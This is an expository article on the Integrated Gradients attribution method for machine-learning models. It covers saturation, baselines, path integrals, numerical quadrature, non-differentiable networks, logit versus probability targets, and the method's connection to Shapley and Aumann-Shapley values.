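# Integrated Gradients: attributing a model's prediction by a path integral, and its link to Aumann-Shapley values

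## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

Integrated Gradients is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Applied to a network that grades photographs of the retina for disease, it gives every pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the grade and negative if it lowered it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it the most widely used of the methods that integrate a model's gradients along a path. Economists had already used the same formula to divide a joint cost among the parties whose demands caused it.

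### The attribution problem

For attribution, a trained model is a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x1, ..., xn), and returns a number F(x). The n numbers are the features, such as pixel intensities in an image or laboratory values in a patient's record. A text model first turns each word into a vector of numbers, called the word's embedding, and those numbers serve as its features.

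Many models return several numbers, and anyone who wants an explanation has to choose which one to explain. An image classifier may return a thousand scores, one for each kind of object it can recognise, and the attributions for "dog" and "cat" differ even when the photograph is the same. One must also choose between the raw score for a class and the probability that a final step, the softmax, computes from all the raw scores. Sarpong and Commey use the raw score, while Sundararajan and colleagues mostly explain the probability.

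Once the output is fixed, an attribution is a list of n numbers (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of feature i to F(x). For images, people usually view the list as a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture. We need to be exact about what the numbers mean, partly because two practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially if they do not know which method produced it, as Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning*.

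Attribution is a narrow problem, which Sarpong and Commey distinguish from interpretability, explanation and causal analysis. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, and treat explanation as a wider category that also includes examples and rules. In a model of hospital admissions, a large attribution to a patient's postcode describes the function the model computes; moving house might not improve the patient's health. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state.

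### Slopes, and why they work for linear models

The natural place to look for a feature's contribution is the slope of the function. The partial derivative of F with respect to feature i, written ∂F/∂xi, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves by a tiny amount and every other feature stays where it is:

∂F/∂xi = the limit, as h goes to 0, of [F(x1, ..., xi + h, ..., xn) − F(x1, ..., xn)] / h

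The gradient of F at x is the list of all n partial derivatives at that point. Take F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 at the input (1, 2), where F equals 2. The partial derivatives are 2·x1·x2 = 4 and x1² = 1, so the gradient is (4, 1). Raising x1 by 0.01 increases the output by about 0.04, and raising x2 by 0.01 increases it by 0.01. Gradients are easy to obtain for neural networks, because every standard software library computes them for training.

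In a linear model, F(x) = b + w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn, the partial derivative for feature i is the coefficient wi at every input. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value gives a good attribution. Suppose a model prices a house, in thousands, at 50 plus 2 for each square metre and 10 for each room. It prices an 80-square-metre house with three rooms at 240, of which area contributes 160 and rooms contribute 30. These contributions add up to 190, the difference between the price and the model's constant of 50. They account for the whole difference because each slope is constant and no feature's effect depends on the value of another.

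Practitioners still use weight times feature value as an attribution. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* gives this method for linear and logistic regression, with the feature values standardised first. A standardised value measures how far a feature lies from its average, so a house of average size gets an attribution of zero for its size. Standardising therefore makes each attribution an implicit comparison with the average house.

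For a model that is not linear, the obvious analogue replaces the coefficient with the partial derivative at the input. The result is gradient times input:

ai = xi · ∂F/∂xi

Sundararajan and colleagues call this product a reasonable starting point, but the attributions it gives may not add up to the change in the output. For F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 at (1, 2), it gives 1·4 = 4 for x1 and 2·1 = 2 for x2. These total 6, although the output rises by only 2, from 0 at (0, 0). The total is too large because the slope is steeper at (1, 2) than on the way there from (0, 0), and the product applies that final slope to the whole path.

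### When the function flattens

The opposite error is worse, because it can make an important feature disappear. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one input and one unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). This gives f(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. The function f rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1.

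| x | f(x) | Slope at x | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input matches the function's output up to the bend, then drops to zero because the function is flat from there on. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2, the method gives the only feature an attribution of zero, even though that feature raised the output from 0 to 1.

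Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input adds up to the right total only when the function is linear. This is a little too strong, because the products also add up in a ReLU network without constant terms, where doubling the input doubles the output. The flat stretch in f depends on its constants, the two 1s. But networks commonly have such constants, and whether trained networks saturate in practice can be measured.

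In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper that already uses the name "integrated gradients", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on thirty random ImageNet photographs. They multiplied every pixel by a factor α that ran from 0, a black image, to 1, the original. The score of the winning class flattened out as α rose in all thirty cases, and in most of them this happened by about α = 0.2. The softmax, which squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1, can't alone explain this, because the raw scores and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too. They suspect that training is responsible, because once a network has learned a feature well, a typical input lies far from the boundary between classes, and small changes to it no longer matter.

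One photograph in the same paper shows the consequence. GoogLeNet labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on the background, the researchers blacked out those regions, and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. The usual objection to such tests is that a score may fall only because the network was not trained on pictures with black patches. That objection has little force here because the score did not fall, though this is still a single picture. When the researchers dimmed the whole photograph instead, the gradients at low brightness were far larger and lay on the camera.

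Text models behave similarly. A language model in the 2016 study gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient-based scores of the four preceding words added up to about 0.003, and the score for "more", the word that most obviously makes "than" likely, was slightly negative. Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and its four scores added up to 0.5322, close to the model's probability for "than".

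The same difficulty arises in recent work on the internals of language models, where researchers try to find which connections inside a network carry a given behaviour. A quick way to estimate a connection's effect is to multiply the change in its signal by a gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that a gradient from a single point underestimates the effect wherever the function is locally flat, even if the connection matters causally. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages gradients along a line between two inputs. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods while tracing how a number mentioned in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. The averaged version recovered the behaviour better in seven of eight comparisons. In one Llama model, instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) lowered the single-gradient score from 0.958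 to 0.840, while the averaged version stayed above 0.91 in every instruction-tuned model.

### Contribution compared with what?

A zero gradient at x = 2 correctly gives the effect of a small change to x. How much x contributed to the output is a different question, which can be answered only after choosing another value of x for comparison. The feature has raised f by 1 compared with x = 0, but by 0 compared with x = 1.

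Sundararajan and colleagues explain the need for a baseline by how people assign blame. When we hold a cause responsible for an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A neural network needs a number in every input position, so a feature cannot simply be left out. Instead, the baseline x' = (x1', ..., xn') gives each feature a value that represents its absence. They suggest a black image for image models and an embedding of zeros for text models. The attributions then divide the difference F(x) − F(x') among the features. If the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, as GoogLeNet's is for a black image, this difference is nearly equal to the score itself.

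An attribution explains a prediction relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attribution without making either one wrong. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), using two baselines where the output is 0, so the total to be divided is 1 in both cases. From the baseline (0, 0), both features have to increase before the output does, and Integrated Gradients gives each of them 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the input, and it receives the full 1.

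In applied work the baseline often has a plain meaning. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* uses the example of a network that predicts how long a bike ride will take. If the baseline is the median ride, each attribution measures how far a feature such as the weather moved the prediction from that median. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which deals with graph-based models of the Earth system, uses the climatological mean of each field as its baseline. A positive attribution then means that a value pushes the forecast above the model's output for average conditions. It is often much less clear than in these two cases which baseline should represent absence.

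### What the Google researchers wanted

Before Sundararajan and colleagues published their method in 2017, others had already used baselines to get past saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the prediction back through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT, for example, uses the difference between each unit's activity at the input and at the baseline, which can be large even where the gradient is close to zero. But the result can depend on how the network is built, so two networks that return identical outputs for every input may receive different attributions. Plain gradients depend only on the function, but they suffer from saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that handles saturation, depends only on the function, and needs no access to the network's internals beyond a few calls to the ordinary gradient routine.

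Its other aim was to justify an attribution method without relying on experiments. If a heatmap highlights something odd, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and the researchers found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that had them.

They also wanted attributions to help with debugging. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, they noticed that several carbon atoms had exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although the atoms had different neighbours. This happened because the network's single convolution layer did not mix in enough information about each atom's surroundings. In a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the attributions showed that the model treated the word "charles"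 as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a quirk it had evidently learned from its training data.

Integrated Gradients computes each feature's attribution by multiplying the feature's change between baseline and input by the average partial derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature along the straight line between the two.

Integrated Gradients is now a routine tool. Google Cloud uses it for the neural networks in its BigQuery database service, and the *Introduction* to Captum, an open-source library for the neural-network framework PyTorch, lists it among the library's algorithms. *GRIPHIN*, a 2026 study of how strongly molecules bind to their targets, used Captum to apply it. In intensive care, *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) applied it to a model that predicts patients' risk from twelve hours of measurements. That study summed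 each variable's attributions over the twelve hours, took the absolute value of each sum, and averaged over patients, so its published figures show how strongly each variable moved the predictions but not in which direction.

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers have used Integrated Gradients to highlight areas relevant to metastasis in lymph-node slides, and often treat it as a reference for judging other methods. It still has no standardised place in prospective or regulatory work, which the review attributes to problems of scale and difficulty interpreting the results. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* cautions that an attribution can reveal that a model relies on a feature but cannot establish that the model is fair or sound.

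## How the integral along the straight path is defined and computed

Sundararajan and colleagues write the average slope along the line from baseline to input as an integral, so that feature i receives

IGi = (xi − xi') · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x' + t·(x − x')) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + t·(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. For a photograph with a black baseline, increasing t brightens the whole picture evenly from black to the original. Because t covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero, whatever its partial derivative.

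### Why the attributions add up

The formula comes from applying the chain rule to the output along the line. Write g(t) = F(x' + t·(x − x')) for the model's output at position t, so that g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). As t increases, all the features move together, feature i at the constant speed xi − xi'. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

g'(t) = (x1 − x1')·∂F/∂x1 + ... + (xn − xn')·∂F/∂xn

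where every partial derivative is the one at position t. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and each term on the right becomes one feature's attribution:

F(x) − F(x') = IG1 + ... + IGn

This property is called completeness. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) describes the method as an application of the gradient theorem for line integrals, in which each feature's attribution is its own term of the sum.

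The terms leave no remainder, even when features act jointly, because the path is divided into ever smaller steps. If F = x1·x2 and both features grow by h, the output grows by h·x2 + h·x1 + h². The h² piece belongs to neither feature alone. But a path from 0 to 1 contains 1/h such steps, so these pieces add up to h, which vanishes as the steps shrink.

### A worked example and the rule for monomials

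For F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), the line consists of the points (t, 2t). The partial derivatives there are 2·x1·x2 = 4t² and x1² = t², so

IG1 = 1 · ∫₀¹ 4t² dt = 4/3

IG2 = 2 · ∫₀¹ t² dt = 2/3

The two attributions add up to 2, the full increase in the output. The slopes average 4/3 and 1/3 along the line, whereas gradient times input uses the slopes at the input, which are 4 and 1.

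The method also handles the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for which gradient times input gave zero at x = 2 because the function is flat there. The slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2, so the average slope along the path is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives the feature an attribution of 1, equal to the full increase in f.

In the two-feature example x1 gets twice as much as x2, although x2 moved twice as far. The exponents explain this. A monomial is a product of powers, F(x) = x1^m1 · ... · xn^mn, and we can write M for the sum of its exponents. With a baseline of zero, the partial derivative for feature i at position t is mi · t^(M−1) · F(x)/xi, provided xi is not zero. Multiplying by xi and integrating gives

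IGi = mi · F(x) · ∫₀¹ t^(M−1) dt = (mi / M) · F(x)

Each feature's share of the monomial's value is therefore its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. In x1²·x2 the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 at every input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derive the rule for any baseline, with xi − xi' in place of xi. They consider the result equitable, arguing that if one feature has exponent 100 and another has exponent 1, the first should get 100/101 of the total, as it does under this rule, because an equal split would ignore the structure of the function.

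The rule extends to polynomials because the attributions of a sum are the sums of the attributions, but one must first rewrite the polynomial in terms of differences from the baseline. Suppose the baseline in the example were (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). With u = x1 and v = x2 − 1, the function becomes u²·(1 + v) = u² + u²·v. At the input (1, 2), both terms equal 1. x1 receives all of u² and two thirds of u²·v, so the attributions are 5/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2.

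### Other paths give other splits

The chain-rule argument works just as well for a path that isn't straight. Take any path γ(t) = (γ1(t), ..., γn(t)) that begins at the baseline, ends at the input and is smooth except perhaps at a few corners. Feature i now moves at the speed γi'(t), which can vary, and its attribution is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi'(t) dt

Sundararajan and colleagues call every attribution of this form a path method, and Integrated Gradients is the path method for the straight line. For a smooth function, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x') on every path, but the division of that total among the input features depends on the path.

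Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x1·x2, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Since ∂F/∂x1 = x2, the attribution of x1 is the integral of x2 with respect to x1, which is the area under the path when x1 is on the horizontal axis. The attribution of x2 is the area above the path. The two areas fill the unit square, so the attributions always sum to 1.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x1 (area under) | x2 (area above) |
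|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve x2 = x1² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the feature that moves later gets more attribution because the slope for each feature equals the other feature's value, which is larger by then. The finite-player Shapley value averages the attributions from the two stepwise paths.

The integral depends on the path's shape but not on the speed along it. If the point moves slowly near the baseline and then quickly toward the input, it spends more time near the baseline, but the smaller γi'(t) there exactly offsets the extra time. Software can therefore sample the line unevenly, as long as it weights the samples accordingly.

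### Networks with kinks

A network built from ReLU units has kinks, where its slope jumps and it has no derivative. The function f above has one at x = 1. Leaving out a single point doesn't change an integral, so the calculation for f was correct, but a general proof needs more care.

Sundararajan and colleagues state the summation result for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere", meaning that the points without a derivative form a set of measure zero (one with no length on a line, no area in a plane and no volume in space). In a footnote, they also require the function to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be continuous outside a set of measure zero. Lerma and Lucas argue that these conditions are too weak and give two counterexamples.

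One example is Cantor's staircase function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. These flat stretches have a total length of 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The integral of the slope, and therefore the attribution to x, is zero even though the function rises by 1.

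The other counterexample, max(x1, x2), is much closer to real networks. It has a kink only along the line x1 = x2, which has zero area, so the function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line. At each point on the path, raising x1 slightly increases the output at rate 1, while lowering x1 slightly doesn't change it. The same is true of x2, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the path, and Integrated Gradients is undefined.

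Lerma and Lucas repair the result with two assumptions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant K the output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. It must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The proof then has three steps:

1. A smooth path from baseline to input is Lipschitz continuous, because its speed is bounded. The output along the path, g(t) = F(γ(t)), is therefore Lipschitz continuous too.
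2. Lipschitz functions belong to the absolutely continuous functions, for which the fundamental theorem of calculus holds. So g(1) − g(0) is the integral of g'(t). Cantor's function is not absolutely continuous, and drops out here.
3. The chain rule applies wherever F is differentiable, which by assumption is almost everywhere on the path. It turns g'(t) into the sum of one term per feature, as before.

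Common layers such as ReLU and max pooling are Lipschitz continuous, so for ordinary networks the assumption about the path is the one more likely to fail. If we fix the baseline and draw the input at random from a continuous distribution, the path has probability zero of staying on a kink. But photographs are not random points, and their paths can stay on one. If a photograph has a patch of uniform colour and the baseline is black, neighbouring positions in a convolutional network can have equal activity at every brightness. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, then has a tie along the entire path.

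Automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients in deep-learning libraries, returns a value even at kinks, where the gradient is undefined. Bolte and Pauwels studied these values in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) and introduced conservative fields, a kind of generalised gradient for which the chain rule still holds along curves. According to *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026), the outputs of automatic differentiation belong to such a field for all semialgebraic functions, a class that includes every network made of linear layers, ReLU and max.

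This keeps the total correct but doesn't settle how it is split between the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that max(x1, x2) equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so the gradient on the diagonal is (0, 1) and x2 gets all the attribution. Programming the same function as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1. The gradient's components add up to 1 in both cases, but the attributions depend on how the function is written, when they should depend only on the function itself. In the uniform patch the effect is probably slight, because the tied positions respond to neighbouring pixels that look the same.

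Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect kinked networks to smooth ones in another way. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function

sα(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz)) / α

which has no kink and approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the attributions of the smoothed network converge to those of the original, as long as almost all of the straight path lies in a region where the original is smooth and the gradients converge. So rounding off the corners a little changes the attributions only a little. Their theorem doesn't cover a path that stays on a kink. For max written as above, however, softplus has the slope 1/2 at zero for every α, and the smoothed function gives each feature 1/2 on the diagonal, which is the answer one would want.

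### Approximating the integral

For a network there is usually no formula for the integral, so software replaces it with a weighted average over m points on the line:

1. Choose m positions t1, ..., tm between 0 and 1, with weights w1, ..., wm that add up to 1.
2. Construct the input x' + tk·(x − x') for each position.
3. Compute the gradient of F at each of these inputs.
4. For each feature, take the weighted average of its partial derivatives and multiply it by xi − xi'.
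5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x'). The difference between them is the completeness gap.

The positions and weights make up a quadrature rule. Sundararajan and colleagues used the simplest kind, which divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. With one step this is just the gradient at the input times the feature's change. On the running example, where the exact attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, the common rules give:

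| Rule | Points | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints | 10 | 1.540 | 0.770 | 2.310 |
| Left endpoints | 10 | 1.140 | 0.570 | 1.710 |
| Trapezoidal | 11 | 1.340 | 0.670 | 2.010 |
| Midpoints | 10 | 1.330 | 0.665 | 1.995 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2.000 |

Both slopes increase along the line, so the right-endpoint rule overestimates them in every step. The midpoint rule is much more accurate with the same number of gradient evaluations, because the errors within each step nearly cancel. If the gradient varies smoothly, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the endpoint rules and quarters that of the midpoint and trapezoidal rules.

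Gauss-Legendre quadrature sets the positions and weights of its m points so that it integrates every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly. Two points are enough here because the slopes are polynomials of degree 2. The advantage shrinks for ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at every kink the line crosses, so a low-degree polynomial fits it poorly.

Almost all the computation goes into the gradients. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the partial derivatives for every feature at once, so m points need m such pairs of passes regardless of the number of features. The points are independent, so software can process many of them in one batch if memory allows. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a step took about 1.6 milliseconds on average, so 200 steps would take about a third of a second. *Guided Perturbation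 Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a study of detecting maliciously altered text, reports 0.043 seconds per sample for 10 steps and 0.296 seconds for 100.

### How many steps, and where

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true change in the model's output. They told developers to check the sum and add steps if it was off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because its network was highly nonlinear.

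Libraries have since moved to better quadrature rules. Captum defaults to 50 Gauss-Legendre points and also offers left, right, midpoint and trapezoidal sums, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. Seldon's Alibi library has the same default. Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule because it is more accurate than a left-endpoint sum, according to DEEL-AI's *Integrated Gradients* page. Researchers often use more points than the defaults. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, used 200 in its comparisons.

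The number of steps needed depends on how the attributions will be used. In the altered-text study, the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) kept rising, from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100, but the ranking used to pick out the altered words had levelled off by 25. Identifying the most important words evidently takes fewer steps than producing attributions for use in another calculation.

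Equal steps also place unnecessary gradient evaluations where the gradient hardly changes. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) derive a bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum. Each step contributes half the rate at which the gradient changes there, times the square of the step's length, so short steps where the gradient changes fast keep the bound small. For an image classifier and a black baseline, the gradient changes fast at about t = 0.1, when the picture becomes bright enough for the network to respond. Swain and Singhi estimated the best step positions once per model from 200 images and used them for roughly 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the completeness gap relative to the true change.

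| Points | Evenly spaced | Positions chosen by Swain and Singhi |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Choosing the positions of the points helps a lot when there are few points, but hardly at all when there are 128. With 128 evenly spaced points, the average gap on this network, InceptionV3, is still above the 5% originally advised. The comparison doesn't show whether chosen positions would also beat the Gauss-Legendre or midpoint rule.

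One can also use more points for the harder integrals. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 different references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, against 262,144 if every reference had received 2,048 points. *XU-RS* did not run the larger calculation, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

The integral can be computed exactly for some networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the straight path divides into segments on which the gradient is constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find the endpoints of these segments layer by layer. They then compute one gradient per segment, multiply it by the feature's change over that segment, and add up the products. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path from 0 to 2 has two segments, which contribute 1 and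 0. Swain and Singhi object that this method needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, and that many modern architectures contain attention or normalisation layers, which are not piecewise linear.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, change the network instead. They build graph networks whose only nonlinear step is z + θ·z², with θ learned in training, so the raw score is a polynomial in the inputs. Each block can double the degree, so four blocks give a degree of at most 16. The slopes then have a degree of at most 15, and eight Gauss-Legendre points integrate them exactly. In the experiments, the completeness gap fell to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic at eight points. The polynomial networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets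 and gained slightly on the fifth. The approach is attractive when the architecture can be chosen in advance, but it doesn't help explain an existing network that uses other nonlinearities.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

For a classifier, F can be the raw score of a class, also called its logit, or the probability that the softmax computes from the logits z1, ..., zk:

yc = e^zc / (e^z1 + ... + e^zk)

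Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that Integrated Gradients should explain the probability. Suppose someone adds the same function s(x) to every logit. The factor e^{s(x)} cancels in the softmax fraction, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the attributions for each logit change by the attributions of s. Explaining logits would therefore give different explanations for two classifiers with identical probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier with Grad-CAM, another gradient-based heatmap method. Adding a term that depended on one corner of the last pooling layer badly distorted the heatmaps for logits and left those for probabilities unchanged.

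Lerma and Lucas reject the argument that the two networks are different functions if the logits are the real output. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, they argue, so the logits are an intermediate result. That seems right about training, but it doesn't oblige the user to explain probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that integrate gradients performed better when they explained logits. Logits are also easier to handle numerically, because a probability can climb from near 0 to near 1 within a short stretch of the line, where evenly spaced points may miss most of the change. Feng and colleagues had to explain logits because the softmax is not a polynomial.

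The two choices answer different questions. The slope of a probability is

∂yc/∂xi = yc · (∂zc/∂xi − Σk yk · ∂zk/∂xi)

so it measures how much a feature favours class c over the classes in general, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises all the logits equally gets nothing. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which calls the choice a matter of debate, derives a similar result for Grad-CAM: the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the class heatmaps. To find out why a network preferred one particular class to another, one can also explain the difference between their two logits. The function s cancels there too, and no softmax flattens the result.

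### What a small completeness gap verifies

Captum can return the completeness gap as a "convergence delta", which its documentation describes as a possible proxy for the correctness of the approximation. The sum of all the features' terms is g'(t), the rate at which the output changes along the line, and Feng and colleagues show that the gap equals the numerical error in integrating it. A large gap therefore proves that at least some attributions are inaccurate, and the usual remedy is to use more points.

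The gap can be small even when the attributions are inaccurate, because errors in different features can cancel. For F = x1 + x1² − x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact attributions are 2 and −1. A single right-endpoint sample gives 3 and −2, but these still add up to the correct total of 1, so the gap is zero. Using more points would make both attributions more accurate without changing the gap. As Swain and Singhi point out, the gap is only a lower bound on the combined size of the individual errors.

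Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much this matters on three networks trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They chose the number of samples by the completeness check, following the 2017 advice, and compared the resulting attributions with the exact ones. The average relative error was between 25% and 45%, so passing the check did not guarantee accurate attributions. They used left-endpoint sums, and found that the trapezoidal rule was considerably more accurate with fewer samples, so current library defaults may well do better.

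A more direct test is to increase the number of points and check whether the individual attributions change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies this test to the contributions of separate routes through a network, on 1,012 images. The total gap was below 1% of the output change even with as few as eight steps. The researchers also compared the individual contributions with their values at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution, and the sets of top-ranked routes overlapped by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images. This test takes several times as much computation as the completeness check, but one can run it on a small sample of inputs and then fix the number of steps for the rest.

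The check is useless when a method forces the total to be right. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output probability among its layers, credits each step with the change in output observed over that step. The total is then exact for any number of steps, so the gap cannot be used to choose that number.

Comparing methods by their gaps can also mislead. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a variant that follows assumed causal relations between features. On a dataset with 6,941 features, its median gap was 0.0675, about twenty times the 0.00334 of ordinary Integrated Gradients. The paper attributes the larger gap to an extra numerical approximation, not to worse attributions. This is a reasonable interpretation, because the gap doesn't measure whether the path was sensible. For F = x1·x2, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a gap of zero once the integral is exact,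 including the one that gives x1 zero attribution.

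## Why the result is an Aumann-Shapley value

Attributions add up to the change in the output along every path from baseline to input, so completeness alone can't justify choosing the straight path. A reason to choose it comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among a finite number of players, each of whom either takes part or stays out. He and Robert Aumann later extended this solution to games with so many players that each has a negligible effect. Integrated Gradients applies the extended solution to the features of a model.

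### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has n players and a function v, which gives the worth v(S) of every group S of players. The empty group is worth zero. Suppose the players arrive one at a time. If the group S is already there when player i arrives, the worth rises by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the player's marginal contribution. A player may add a lot when arriving early and nothing when arriving late, or the reverse. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging the marginal contribution over all n! orders:

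φi = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't include player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In each order the contributions add up to the worth of all the players together, so their averages do too. Shapley proved that this is the only division that has this property, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives each player the sum of their shares from two games when those games are added together.

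To use the Shapley value on a model, we have to decide what the model returns when some features are absent. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give the features in a set S their input values and keep all the others at their baseline values. They define v(S) as the resulting change in the output from its baseline value, and they call the Shapley value of v Baseline Shapley.

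In the running example, F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), the two features can change from baseline to input in only two orders. If x1 changes first, F stays at 0 because x2 is still 0, and changing x2 then adds the full 2 to F. If x2 changes first, x1 adds the full 2.

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

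Baseline Shapley therefore gives each feature 1, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3.

Other ways of treating absent features lead to other attributions. SHAP, for example, defines v(S) as the model's average output over the data, given the values of the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem this can cause with the model y², which ignores a second feature x. In their data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, and in almost all the other cases x = 1 and y is 1 or 2. Knowing that x is 5 therefore implies that y is 5, so each feature gets 11.25 at the input (5, 5). This attribution reflects how informative x is about the prediction in these data rather than how the function depends on x. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give x zero.

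### Dividing each feature into pieces

Baseline Shapley changes each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. To connect this method to Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into many equal pieces, treat each piece as a player, and compute the Shapley value of this larger game. A feature's attribution is the sum of its pieces' values.

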